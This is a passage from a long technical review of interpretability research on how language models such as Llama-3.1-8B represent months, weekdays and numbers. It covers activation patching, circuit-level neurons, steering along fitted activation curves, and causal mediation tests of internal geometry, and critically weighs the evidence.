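Patching between tasks provides stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues joined the answer subspaces for months and addition, and swapped their contents between the two kinds of prompt at layer 18. Patching from "6+8=" into a month question should make the model answer February. The patched model gave the expected answer about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. Across months, weekdays and hours, the expected answer appeared in at least 40% of cases.

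In the other direction, they patched from month questions into unrelated sums. The model gave either the expected total or a number exactly 100 too high in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Month questions with totals of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is September.

The patch also showed where some mistakes arise. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When the researchers patched from month questions it had answered incorrectly, the right total still appeared in 63% of cases, so in those cases the model had done the addition but failed to convert the total to the correct month.

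Makelov and colleagues showed that a learned subspace can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. That is less of a concern here because the searches for months and addition were separate, so neither could have trained a route between the two tasks. But the patch shows only that later layers can convert a number into a month. Showing that the model depends on the same addition to answer ordinary month questions would require evidence about the parts that produce the total.

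### Decimal circles and 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked at how the model represents the total. They trained probes on plain sums for every period up to 150, and periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out. These repeating components are called Fourier features, after the mathematical method of building a function from waves. When the researchers applied the same probes to layer 18 activations from the calendar questions, they again found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7, 12 or 24.

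The model therefore does seem to calculate with circles, but they are the decimal circles it also uses for numbers. These circles also explain the answers that were too high by 100, because each circle's period divides 100, so 14 and 114 share a point on every circle.

The steering experiment tried to change July into June by overwriting the angles of these circles. Its tenfold scaling could easily create a state the model never reaches by itself.

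Results also varied by prompt. The intervention worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". By itself, this experiment shows that the directions can influence the answer, but it is weak evidence that they account for the whole calculation at their normal size.

The neurons provide a test at natural strength. The researchers looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write mostly into the answer subspace for addition, and chose a cut-off by eye that left 28, or 0.2% of the layer. Almost every neuron that passed the same cut-off for months, weekdays or hours was among them. The researchers then set either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero:

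| Task | Intact accuracy | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The calendar rows cover questions that add no more than one full cycle. The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to accuracy on all four tasks. Accuracy without them is still well above chance, so the model must have other ways to reach some answers. Setting the neurons to zero also lowered accuracy on rephrased questions, though the model was already poor at several of those.

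The neurons fall into groups that match the circles. For example, neurons in the period 5 group respond in a pattern that repeats every five numbers and write to the circle with period 5. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. In 17 of the 28, one reading responds mainly to the starting hour and the other to the number being added. In one of these neurons, the first reading responds to hours divisible by five and the second to additions of one, six, eleven and so on. Together, the neurons in a group push the activation towards the correct angle for the sum.

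Two neurons deal with whether the total is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, such as the month just before or after the right one. This is more informative than a general fall in accuracy, because the neurons' proposed role predicts this kind of mistake.

The account fits weekdays least well. Patching from a weekday question into a sum gave numbers four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Yet overwriting the decimal circles worked best when the researchers treated Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and admit that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The evidence that the model uses the same addition for weekdays therefore comes more from the shared neurons than from these predictions.

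The findings also cover only one model and only questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February, so the late month circle could take part in that conversion or simply result from it.

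## Steering along a curve fitted to the activations

The month circle that Feucht and colleagues found in layers 22 to 25 lies at the last token, where the model is about to answer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied curves at the same token and asked whether their shape affects the output. They compared interventions that start and end at the same points but take different routes. To change an answer from Monday to Thursday, for example, a researcher can move the activation in a straight line or along a curve that passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

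### Two curves

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions whose answers have a natural order, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Other questions asked for months, letters and people's ages. They recorded the activation at the last token after layer 28 of 32, where they expected the model to have worked out the answer. For each answer, they averaged the activations over all the questions with that answer, which gave seven points for the weekdays. They then fitted a smooth curve that passes exactly through these points, using the 64 directions along which the activations vary most.

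They fitted another curve to the model's outputs. An output here is a list of probabilities, one for each weekday and one for all other words together. To measure how far apart two such lists are, they used the Hellinger distance. It takes the square root of every probability, measures the ordinary distance between the two lists of square roots, and divides by √2:

distance = √(½ × Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

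The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the model gives Monday a probability of 0.9 and Tuesday 0.1. This output is 0.63 away from one that gives Monday 0.1 and Tuesday 0.9, but 0.95 away from one that gives Tuesday 0.1 and Wednesday 0.9. Llama tends to put its leftover probability on neighbouring days, so its outputs also form a ring in calendar order.

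To get the distance between two answers along a curve, the researchers added up many small steps. They then checked how well distances between activations, measured along the activation curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the output curve:

| Task | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
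| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence of a shared arrangement than those for weekdays and months. For weekdays and months, the order in which the curve visits the points came from the positions of the activations, but for letters and ages the researchers supplied it. Suppose the averages for the letters were all equally far apart, with no alphabetical arrangement. A curve drawn through them in alphabetical order would still cover about the same distance between each letter and the next, so the distance along it would be roughly proportional to the number of letters passed. If the output curve were also evenly spaced, the correlation would be close to 1.

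### From Monday to Thursday by two routes

These correlations involve no intervention, so Wurgaft and colleagues next steered the model. Let h₀ and h₁ be the average activations for the starting and final answers, and let t run from 0 to 1. Straight-line steering sets the activation to

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

Steering along the curve instead moves steadily from u₀ to u₁, the positions of the two answers on the curve, and uses the function s to turn each position back into an activation:

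h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

The straight and curved routes can be very different. If seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre and far from every day, while the midpoint of the curve is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, still 1 from the centre.

The researchers measured the outputs at 50 points along each route and averaged them over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday, while along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, an effect they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight lines, words unrelated to the task together received more probability than any single answer.

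Some of this orderliness is guaranteed, because the curve passes through the average activation for Tuesday answers, and putting that activation back at a late layer should make the model answer Tuesday. A chain of short straight lines through the same averages would also pass through the days in order, so it would be a fairer comparison than one long line. Straight-line steering also replaced the whole activation, whereas steering along the curve replaced only the part in the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest from the prompt. Some of the difference in outputs may therefore be unrelated to the path's shape.

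### Working back from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a route along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce the outputs at 20 points on it. The search started from the straight line and could adjust the activations in 32 of the 64 directions. Its objective was to match the outputs, not to stay near the activation curve, but the path it found bent towards that curve.

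The table gives the results in both directions. The departure from the output curve is the sum, over the 50 stops, of the distance from the steered output to the nearest point on that curve, using a measure closely related to the Hellinger distance. The fit is an R² value, which is 1 if a route lies exactly on the activation curve.

| Task | Departure, steering along the curve | Departure, straight-line steering | Fit of the route found by search | Fit of the straight line |
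|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse experiment is the more persuasive, because many different activations can produce the same output, so the search could have found others. Its result is approximate, especially for ages, and the R² leaves out departures in directions where the activation curve doesn't extend. For months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty on changes in the activation's length, which may have pushed the route outwards. But the weekday search had no such penalty, and its fit was similar.

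The same approach worked for an arrangement that the model could only have learned from the prompt. The researchers assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a five-by-five grid. The prompt was a list of 2,048 words produced by moving from square to neighbouring square, from which the model learned which words could come next. Steering across a surface fitted to the activations could move the model's predictions along a single row or column of the grid. Steering in a straight line again produced jumps.

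### A car in a valley

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small video model on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. The model predicts the next frame from the previous one and the driver's action. Its activations form a curve that follows the car's position, but the curve folds back, so the activations for the wall at one end of the track are close to those for the goal at the other end. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances.

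This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. The video model outputs pictures, not probabilities, so the researchers calculated a distribution over positions from an activation's distance from the average activation for each position. The "output" curve is therefore computed from the activations, so we should expect the two curves to match. The pictures are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car that then jumped to its destination.

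Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that geometry plays a causal role in the model's behaviour and is "not merely incidental". Goodfire, the company behind the research, stresses in its summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, that the match could have failed, because a path through the activations might have produced messy, unrelated changes in the output. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that in every task the variable they steered was the answer itself, and that they did not manipulate the intermediate quantities the model uses to reach an answer, a limit that matters for the question of mechanism.

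### Steering at layer 2

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues challenged another assumption, that points between the days on the ring have their own meaning. They fitted the ring in the same way but steered much earlier, at layer 2, before nearly all of the model's computation. They changed the activation at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the full stop.

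Equal steps around the ring now had unequal effects. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. The unevenness from steering at layer 2 also grew steadily through the later layers.

They then mapped how sensitive layer 28 is to small changes at layer 2, at points on, inside and outside the ring. In Llama-3.1-8B, the map has seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, which extend outwards like the spokes of a wheel. These resemble the activation plateaus that researchers have found around ordinary activations. For changes along the ring, sensitivity was 3.71 times as high between the days as at the days in Llama, 6.68 times in Mistral-7B and 1.34 times in GPT-2 XL. For changes in all directions combined, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The pattern is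 strong along the ring in two of the models, but weak or absent in other directions.

The model has a separate word for each day and none for the points in between, which could by itself produce seven steps. To reduce this problem, Gupta and colleagues used sentences after which a weekday is an unlikely next word. The seven weekday names had a combined probability of 0.021 after these sentences, compared with 0.739 after the arithmetic questions. When the researchers also removed the weekday names from the output, the pattern shrank considerably, but the seven peaks remained.

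### Why the layer changes the result

A simple calculation shows how the same movement can look smooth from one layer and step-like from another. Suppose steering near the output lowers the logit difference between Monday and Tuesday evenly from +4 to −4. If these are the only possible answers, the probability of Monday falls gradually:

| Share of the route covered | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
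|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Monday | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The same gradual change would appear between "cat" and "Paris", which have no meaningful values in between. If the researcher steers at an earlier layer and the later layers make the difference ten times as large, nearly all of the change, from 0.98 to 0.02, happens between 45% and 55% of the way. A smooth response near the output is therefore weak evidence of a continuous variable.

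By the same reasoning, a staircase doesn't prove that the early representation consists of separate states, because later layers could be rounding a continuous value to the nearest day. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify ordinary activations.

On the arithmetic questions, the comparison between layers also involves two different tokens. Gupta and colleagues steered the day named in the question at layer 2, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had steered the answer at the last token at layer 28. Steering the named day gave the expected answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the last token didn't work until layer 18, and its success rate reached 83% by layer 31. No single token allows a clean comparison across all layers, because the information moves from one token to the other. The staircase on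 these questions could therefore reflect a difference between the question's day and the answer's day as well as a difference between layers.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain more generally why results depend on the site. They studied 50 concepts in four language models and showed that, for a small push, the change in the probability of a concept's words is the product of three quantities. Capacity is how much the push changes the output at all. Responsiveness is highest when the concept's words start out neither very unlikely nor almost certain. Alignment is whether the push favours those words over others. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while poor alignment could make steering suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

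All three depend on the prompt, and capacity and alignment also depend on the layers that remain. Out of several thousand directions, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones. A direction found at layer 28 may therefore have much less effect at layer 2, even if the same information is present there. Steering always measures a structure together with the computation that follows it, so a claim such as "the weekday ring responds smoothly" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the token and the kind of prompt.

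### What lies between two days

Sensitivity alone can't show whether the ring is continuous, so Gupta and colleagues looked for something the points between days might represent. An obvious candidate is the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early time moves a weekday's activation slightly towards the previous day, and a late time towards the next. If position on the ring represented time, late Monday evening would lie much of the way from Monday to Tuesday.

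Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in sentences that give a clock time and a day, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, a small fraction of the gap between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

They then tested whether the model uses the small part that lies in the plane. They took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. On a continuous clock, this should change the predicted time by many hours. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push off the ring, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. A random push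 of the same size changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The model therefore represents the time of day in a way that affects its predictions, but it doesn't use the position between two days to do so.

Points between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues varied sentences from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to an even split between the two, and likewise for every other pair of days. As the split became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to the line from the centre to one day or the other. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than in the most certain sentences. When the two days were at least two apart, the activations formed two separate groups, and averaging them would have given a point between the days where hardly any activations lie. For neighbouring days, the groups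 were too close to separate cleanly.

Ordinary text is harder to interpret. In 32,799 web page excerpts ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, so many fell between the days' average positions. But when the researchers changed only the last word of an excerpt, they found that the preceding text had shifted the activations for all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius and left seven clear clusters. A point halfway between the averages for Monday and Tuesday can therefore be an ordinary Monday in a particular context, so its position means little until the effect of the context is removed.

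These three tests are stronger evidence against a continuous ring than the staircase is, because each checks a specific idea about what the gaps might contain, and in each case the gaps don't contain it. The tests can't rule out every possibility, and the sceptics' view is easier to support for weekdays because there are only seven of them.

The finding that the ring can be used to control the model still holds. The days lie in calendar order, moving between them changes the answer in the expected way, and even at layer 2 the steps follow the order of the ring. Wurgaft and colleagues also have good evidence that a straight line at layer 28 passes through states with unusual outputs, so anyone who wants to avoid those outputs has reason to steer along the curve. But these results don't show that every point on the curve is a value the model represents, or that the model works out its answers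 by moving along it. Feucht and colleagues' evidence that Llama does the addition at layer 18 is a further reason for caution, since the curve at layer 28 describes an answer the model has already computed.

### A quantity with values in between

Gupta and colleagues call a representation continuous only if intermediate activations occur naturally and affect later computation as intermediate values should. Weekdays are unlikely to meet these conditions, but in *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that does vary continuously. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution with a certain mean and spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers call this the model's belief about the distribution.

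The average activations for lists with the same spread and means from 300 to 700 lie along a smooth, bent curve. Those for lists with the same mean and different spreads lie along another. A point between the averages for 400 and 450 corresponds to a possible input, such as a list with a mean of 425, unlike a point between Monday and Tuesday. The first condition is therefore much easier to meet here.

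Sarfati and colleagues steered the model's predictions from a mean of 300 towards 700 while trying to keep the spread at 100. Steering along a straight line moved the mean as intended, but the spread had grown much larger by the time the mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

However, they steered the activations at the last layer, where we would expect a smooth response whatever the model represents. This experiment therefore provides little evidence on the second condition, and steering at an early layer would test it better. The video model comes closer to meeting both conditions. The car passes through every position on the track in ordinary runs, and the network still has to turn the steered activation into a picture, which shows the car at an intermediate position.

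A model's activations may not follow the fitted curve when its own belief changes. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700. The mean of its predictions moved quickly, but their spread widened sharply and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. The model had left the curve of constant spread and rejoined it at the other end. Predictions can therefore widen naturally on the way from 300 to 700, although the model may reach them through different internal states from those that straight-line steering creates.

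## Checking whether output and internal geometry recover together

Experiments that steer along a curve start from a known geometry and measure the effect on the output. In a patching experiment, the researcher can change an early activation, then check both whether the answer recovers and whether activations in a later layer return to their usual arrangement. If both recover, that does not by itself show that the patch restored the answer by restoring the geometry. Kobrosly ran an experiment of this kind on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

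### YES and NO in a grid

Each prompt describes a grid with eight rows, A00 to A07, and eight columns, B00 to B07, and marks every cell YES or NO. In the clean prompt, the YES cells run down the diagonal, so A00 goes with B00, A01 with B01, and so on. In the corrupt prompt, several rows have YES in the same column. The model has to choose the description that fits the grid. The options include these two patterns, as well as an empty grid and a full one.

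Kobrosly had reason to expect geometry in such a task because, in separate prompts about relations with three to six arguments, the activations at the related tokens tended to have a consistent orientation. For three tokens, the activations usually formed a right-handed set or usually a left-handed one. Kobrosly measured this consistency by entropy, which is 0 bits if every set has the same orientation and 1 bit if they split evenly. When the sets mixed tokens from different relations, the entropy was 0.11 to 0.95 bits higher. This is a regularity in the activations, whereas the grid experiment tests whether changing the arrangement of related tokens changes the answer.

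For each of 32 pairs of prompts, Kobrosly ran the model on the corrupt prompt and moved its layer 5 activations at selected markers towards their clean values in 20 equal steps. The later layers ran normally. Output recovery is the usual recovery score, computed from the clean answer's logit minus the corrupt answer's logit.

Geometry recovery uses a vector v that summarises the activations at layer 35. For each row whose YES has moved, Kobrosly takes the plane spanned by the activations for the row and for a column, and contrasts the plane for the clean column with the plane for the corrupt one. Averaging these contrasts over the rows gives v. The score is

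geometry recovery = (cos(v_patched, v_clean) − cos(v_corrupt, v_clean)) / (1 − cos(v_corrupt, v_clean))

For example, if the corrupt v has a cosine similarity of 0.20 to the clean v and the patch raises this to 0.92, recovery is (0.92 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.90.

Kobrosly multiplied the two scores at each step, so a patch scores well only if both recover at the same time. The area under the curve of this product summarizes the whole path. If both scores rose evenly from 0 to 1, the product would be α² after a fraction α of the path, and the area would be 1/3.

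These are the scores at the end of the path for the two larger models:

| What the patch supplies | 70B: output | 70B: geometry | 405B: output | 405B: geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean marker activations | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.996 | 0.882 |
| Clean arrangement around the corrupt mean | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.881 |
| Corrupt arrangement, randomly rotated | 0.478 | 0.742 | 0.603 | 0.570 |
| Arrangement moved towards a random subspace | 0.130 | 0.612 | 0.230 | 0.352 |
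| Clean mean only | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Noise of the same size | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.023 | −0.027 |

The clean activations restored both the answer and most of the geometry, with areas of 0.378 and 0.365 under the product. Shifting only the mean of the markers did almost nothing, as did noise of the same size.

Kobrosly excluded the 8-billion-parameter model from the main claim because it couldn't do the task. It chose the right description for 25% of the clean prompts, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Its logit differences for the clean and corrupt prompts were almost the same, so a score divided by the gap between them is not very informative.

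### What the controls rule out

Shifting the mean is probably an easy control to beat. If each row has one YES in both grids, the markers have almost the same average in both, so the shift is small. Random noise is a larger change, but it is unlikely to resemble any set of markers.

A better control, which Kobrosly ran in a separate batch, keeps the clean activations at the right tokens but puts them in a random order. In the 405-billion-parameter model, this reduced output recovery to 0.093, compared with 0.991 for the correct order in the same batch. Geometry recovery fell much less, from 0.852 to 0.419. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the random order also recovered less of the output (0.140) than of the geometry (0.309). So the patch has to put the right activation at the right marker, and merely patching important tokens can't explain the main result.

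The arrangement also worked when taken from another clean prompt (an output recovery of 1.009 in the 70B model), but not from another corrupt prompt (0.024). Kobrosly points out that every clean grid has the same diagonal pattern. The clean donor therefore supplied the pattern that the patch was meant to restore, and we can't tell whether the method would carry over to other patterns.

In the same controls, the two scores sometimes recovered by very different amounts. A random order restored about half as much of the geometry as the correct order did, but only about a tenth as much of the output. In the 70B model, moving the arrangement towards a random subspace restored 0.612 of the geometry and 0.130 of the output. These results are compatible with the model using the geometry if the answer changes only once most of the geometry is right. But partial recovery of the geometry is a poor guide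 to whether the answer will recover.

The joint rise of the two scores along the path is weak evidence, because any two quantities that increase along a path will tend to correlate. Their correlation was 0.863 for the successful patch in the 70B model and higher, at 0.918, for the random subspace, which hardly restored the answer.

### Two effects of one cause

The two prompts in a pair differ only in their markers, so an early patch at the markers removes most of the difference between the two runs. If Kobrosly had patched all the markers before the first layer, the corrupt run would have been identical to the clean run, and every measurement would have recovered completely, including the answer, the geometry at layer 35, and any feature of the activations that the model never uses. By layer 5, attention has already carried information from the corrupt markers to other tokens, so patching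 there no longer makes the runs identical, but the later layers still mostly match the clean run.

Later geometry can recover almost completely even in a model that doesn't turn it into a right answer. In the excluded 8B model, which answers at chance, patching in its clean marker activations gave a geometry recovery of 0.922 at layer 20.

A toy network shows what joint recovery leaves open. Let the markers m set two later quantities, the geometry g and something else r, so that g = m and r = m. In one version of the network, the output copies g, and in the other it copies r. The corrupt value of m is 0 and the clean value is 1:

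| Intervention | g | Output if it copies g | Output if it copies r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (corrupt run) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch m to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch m to 1, hold g at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave m at 0, set g to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Patching m gives perfect recovery of both geometry and output in both versions. The versions come apart only when the researcher controls g separately.

### Holding the geometry at its corrupt value

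Causal mediation analysis provides a name for this test. A mediator is a step that lies between a cause and its effect, and here the suspected mediator is the later geometry. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) defines the natural direct effect as the change in the outcome when the researcher intervenes on the input but holds the mediator at its original value. For the grid, this would be

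direct effect = Y(clean markers, corrupt geometry) − Y(corrupt markers, corrupt geometry)

where Y is the logit difference. Suppose the patch normally raises it from −4 to +4. If it reaches only −3 while the geometry stays corrupt, seven eighths of the effect depends on the geometry. If it still reaches +3.5, nearly all of the effect can take another route.

Kadu and colleagues' clamping has the same design, and they also liken it to a direct effect. Such a test is necessary because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, information can always bypass the chosen mediator through the residual stream.

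The opposite test, in the last row of the table, inserts the clean geometry into an otherwise corrupt run. The two tests can disagree in the same way as noising and denoising. If the answer needs both the clean geometry and some other clean signal, as in an AND circuit, only holding the geometry at its corrupt value has an effect. If either signal is enough, as in an OR circuit, only inserting the clean geometry has an effect.

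Holding a geometry fixed is harder in practice than in the toy network. Kobrosly's v is a summary that many different activations share. A researcher could freeze the whole activation at every token used to compute v, but this would also block anything else those tokens carry. Freezing an equally large set of unrelated directions at the same tokens would show how much damage to expect from blocking in general. Both interventions also combine clean and corrupt values in a way that might not occur with any prompt.

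The layer matters too. If information about the grid has already moved to the last token by layer 35, freezing the geometry at that layer would change nothing, even if the model had used the same geometry at layer 20. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, in which patching in layers 16 to 27, where a geometry of categories was clearest, changed the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. The paper interprets this to mean that the useful computation happens while the geometry is still forming.

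### Experiments that come close

Kobrosly did not hold the later geometry fixed, and few studies, if any, do so while patching an early site. The closest experiments block a route through the network or remove a geometry without patching anything earlier. For instance, Cheng and colleagues froze later attention scores at their unsteered values, but those scores are not a geometry.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the layer 12 activation at the written state, but left the text unchanged. A model that uses the activation should apply the next move to the flipped state. Their main model did so in 80% of test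 cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension.

They then kept the edit and cut one attention link at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model produces the next state. Under the first set of rules, this removed 94% of the edit's effect, and restoring the link's contribution brought the effect back. Under the second, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and cutting four links together removed 68.7%. This is good evidence about the path the edit takes. But cutting a link stops everything that passes along it, so the test doesn't identify the form in which the model reads the bit.

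In one case from the same study, the output changed without a matching internal change. Under the first set of rules, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, but only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the hidden bit. Shih and colleagues note that later layers might convert the vector into the right form. Checking this would require a readout after layer 12, so measuring internal states can be informative even when they fail to recover.

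Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a geometry in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. In their prompts, a conference runs from, for example, 13 January to 13 March, and the model has to supply the date that is the same length of time after 13 May. If the three given months are A, B and C, the model has to work out the gap B − A and add it to C, which gives July in this example.

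The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on every combination of months and split the activation at the last token into parts. The part that depends jointly on A and B is

h_AB = (average over C for this A and B) − (overall average) − h_A − h_B

where h_A and h_B are the separate contributions of A and B. They defined the joint parts for the other two pairs in the same way, and whatever remained was the part that depends on all three months together.

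In the middle layers, the activations in h_AB are arranged by the gap between the two months. From layers 17 to 18, the three-month part is arranged by the answer. Subtracting h_AB at layer 15 sharply lowered accuracy and prevented the answer's geometry from forming later. Subtracting the three-month part lowered accuracy similarly, but only after layer 17. Keeping only that part and the overall average after layer 17 gave better accuracy than the unmodified model.

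Together these results support a chain from the gap to the answer's geometry and then to the output. Removing h_AB would not be enough on its own, because it could have damaged the later geometry and the output separately. Removing the later, three-month part shows that the output also depends on it. However, the three-month part contains everything that depends jointly on all three months, in whatever form. Removing it deletes the answer along with its geometry, so the drop in accuracy can't show that the ring-like arrangement matters. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this limit and go on to steer along the gap and the answer.

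They also found strong geometry that the model does not seem to need. The joint parts for B and C and for C and A are neatly arranged by the differences between those months, but subtracting either one hardly changed accuracy. If a researcher restored all three months in a corrupt run, we would expect these arrangements to return along with the right answer. A joint recovery score based on them would be high, even though the model can answer without them.

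### Training a model towards an ideal geometry

Researchers can also change a geometry by training the model. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to form more precisely the decimal circles that Feucht and colleagues had found in it, without ever rewarding a correct answer.

The task was again to name the month that falls a given number of months after another. The 1,074 questions had totals of up to 96, and the original model answered 36.3% of them correctly. Todd and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained an addition of about 55,000 parameters to the MLP in layer 4, using only questions with totals up to 24.

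The training signal came from the last token at layer 18. It covered circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 for both the starting month and the number to add. On the circle with period T, the ideal point for the number n is

centre + 1.45r × (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

where r is the typical distance of the original model's points from their centre. The researchers rotated or reflected each ideal circle to fit the original points as well as possible. The loss was the squared distance between the average activation for each number and its ideal point, plus a term that kept activations for the same number from collapsing together or spreading too far.

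For comparison, they trained another small addition on the correct answers in the usual way:

| Training | All questions | Totals 2–24 (used in training) | Totals 25–48 | Totals 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| On correct answers | 71.9% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
| On geometry only | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

These are the best results from many settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings by performance on totals from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%. It is remarkable that training on geometry worked at all, but it did only about as well as training on answers.

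Accuracy depended on the target arrangement. Placing the same ideal circles in random planes lowered accuracy to 28.4%, and assigning the numbers to the wrong points lowered it to 10.2%. Spacing the numbers evenly along a straight line raised it to 60.5%, and enlarging the original model's imperfect arrangement raised it to 61.9%. Much of the gain therefore came from making the right two numbers easier to read, and the ideal circles raised accuracy further.

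### Patching in the sharpened circles

If the improved circles were what corrected the answers, copying them into the original model should correct its answers too. Todd and colleagues tried this by taking the 14 coordinates that they had trained, setting them to the trained model's values for the same question and leaving the rest of the original activation alone. They compared this with patching the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most:

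| What they patched into the original model at layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% |
| The 14 trained coordinates | 37.3% |
| The 16 directions that had changed most | 68.9% |
| The same 16, averaged over questions with the same total | 60.5% |
| The same 16, averaged over questions with the same number to add | 22.2% |

The 16 directions recovered 88% of the gain from training, while the trained coordinates recovered almost none. The averages suggest why, since most of the improvement remained when the patch carried only the total, but not when it carried only the number to add. Todd and colleagues conclude that cleaner inputs led the model to compute a cleaner total, which lies largely outside the circles they had trained.

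The new weights in layer 4 therefore play the same role as Kobrosly's markers. They come before both the circles and the total, so both can improve even if the circles at layer 18 do not cause the better answer. Todd and colleagues tested this by inserting the geometry without its earlier cause, and the insertion failed in the months task. The grid experiment did not include this test.

Despite this failure, the model may still use circles for the two inputs. The activations at layer 18 already contain the total, so corrections to the inputs may arrive after the model has finished adding. Patching improved circles into an earlier layer, or patching the circles for the total, would be a fairer test of whether the circles' precision matters. Resetting the 14 coordinates in the trained model to their original values would test necessity.

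### Knowing when a line is full

Todd and colleagues repeated the experiment on a task that Gurnee and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model reads text wrapped to a fixed width and has to predict where the next line break belongs. It can infer the width from earlier lines, but it also has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues reported that this character count follows a helix-like curve in the model's activations.

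Llama-3.1-8B has a similar curve. Todd and colleagues averaged its layer 5 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, and three directions captured 96.8% of the variation between the averages. As the count rises, the averages rotate in the plane of two of these directions and move steadily along the third. A full turn takes about 155 characters, so the curve falls just short of one over this range.

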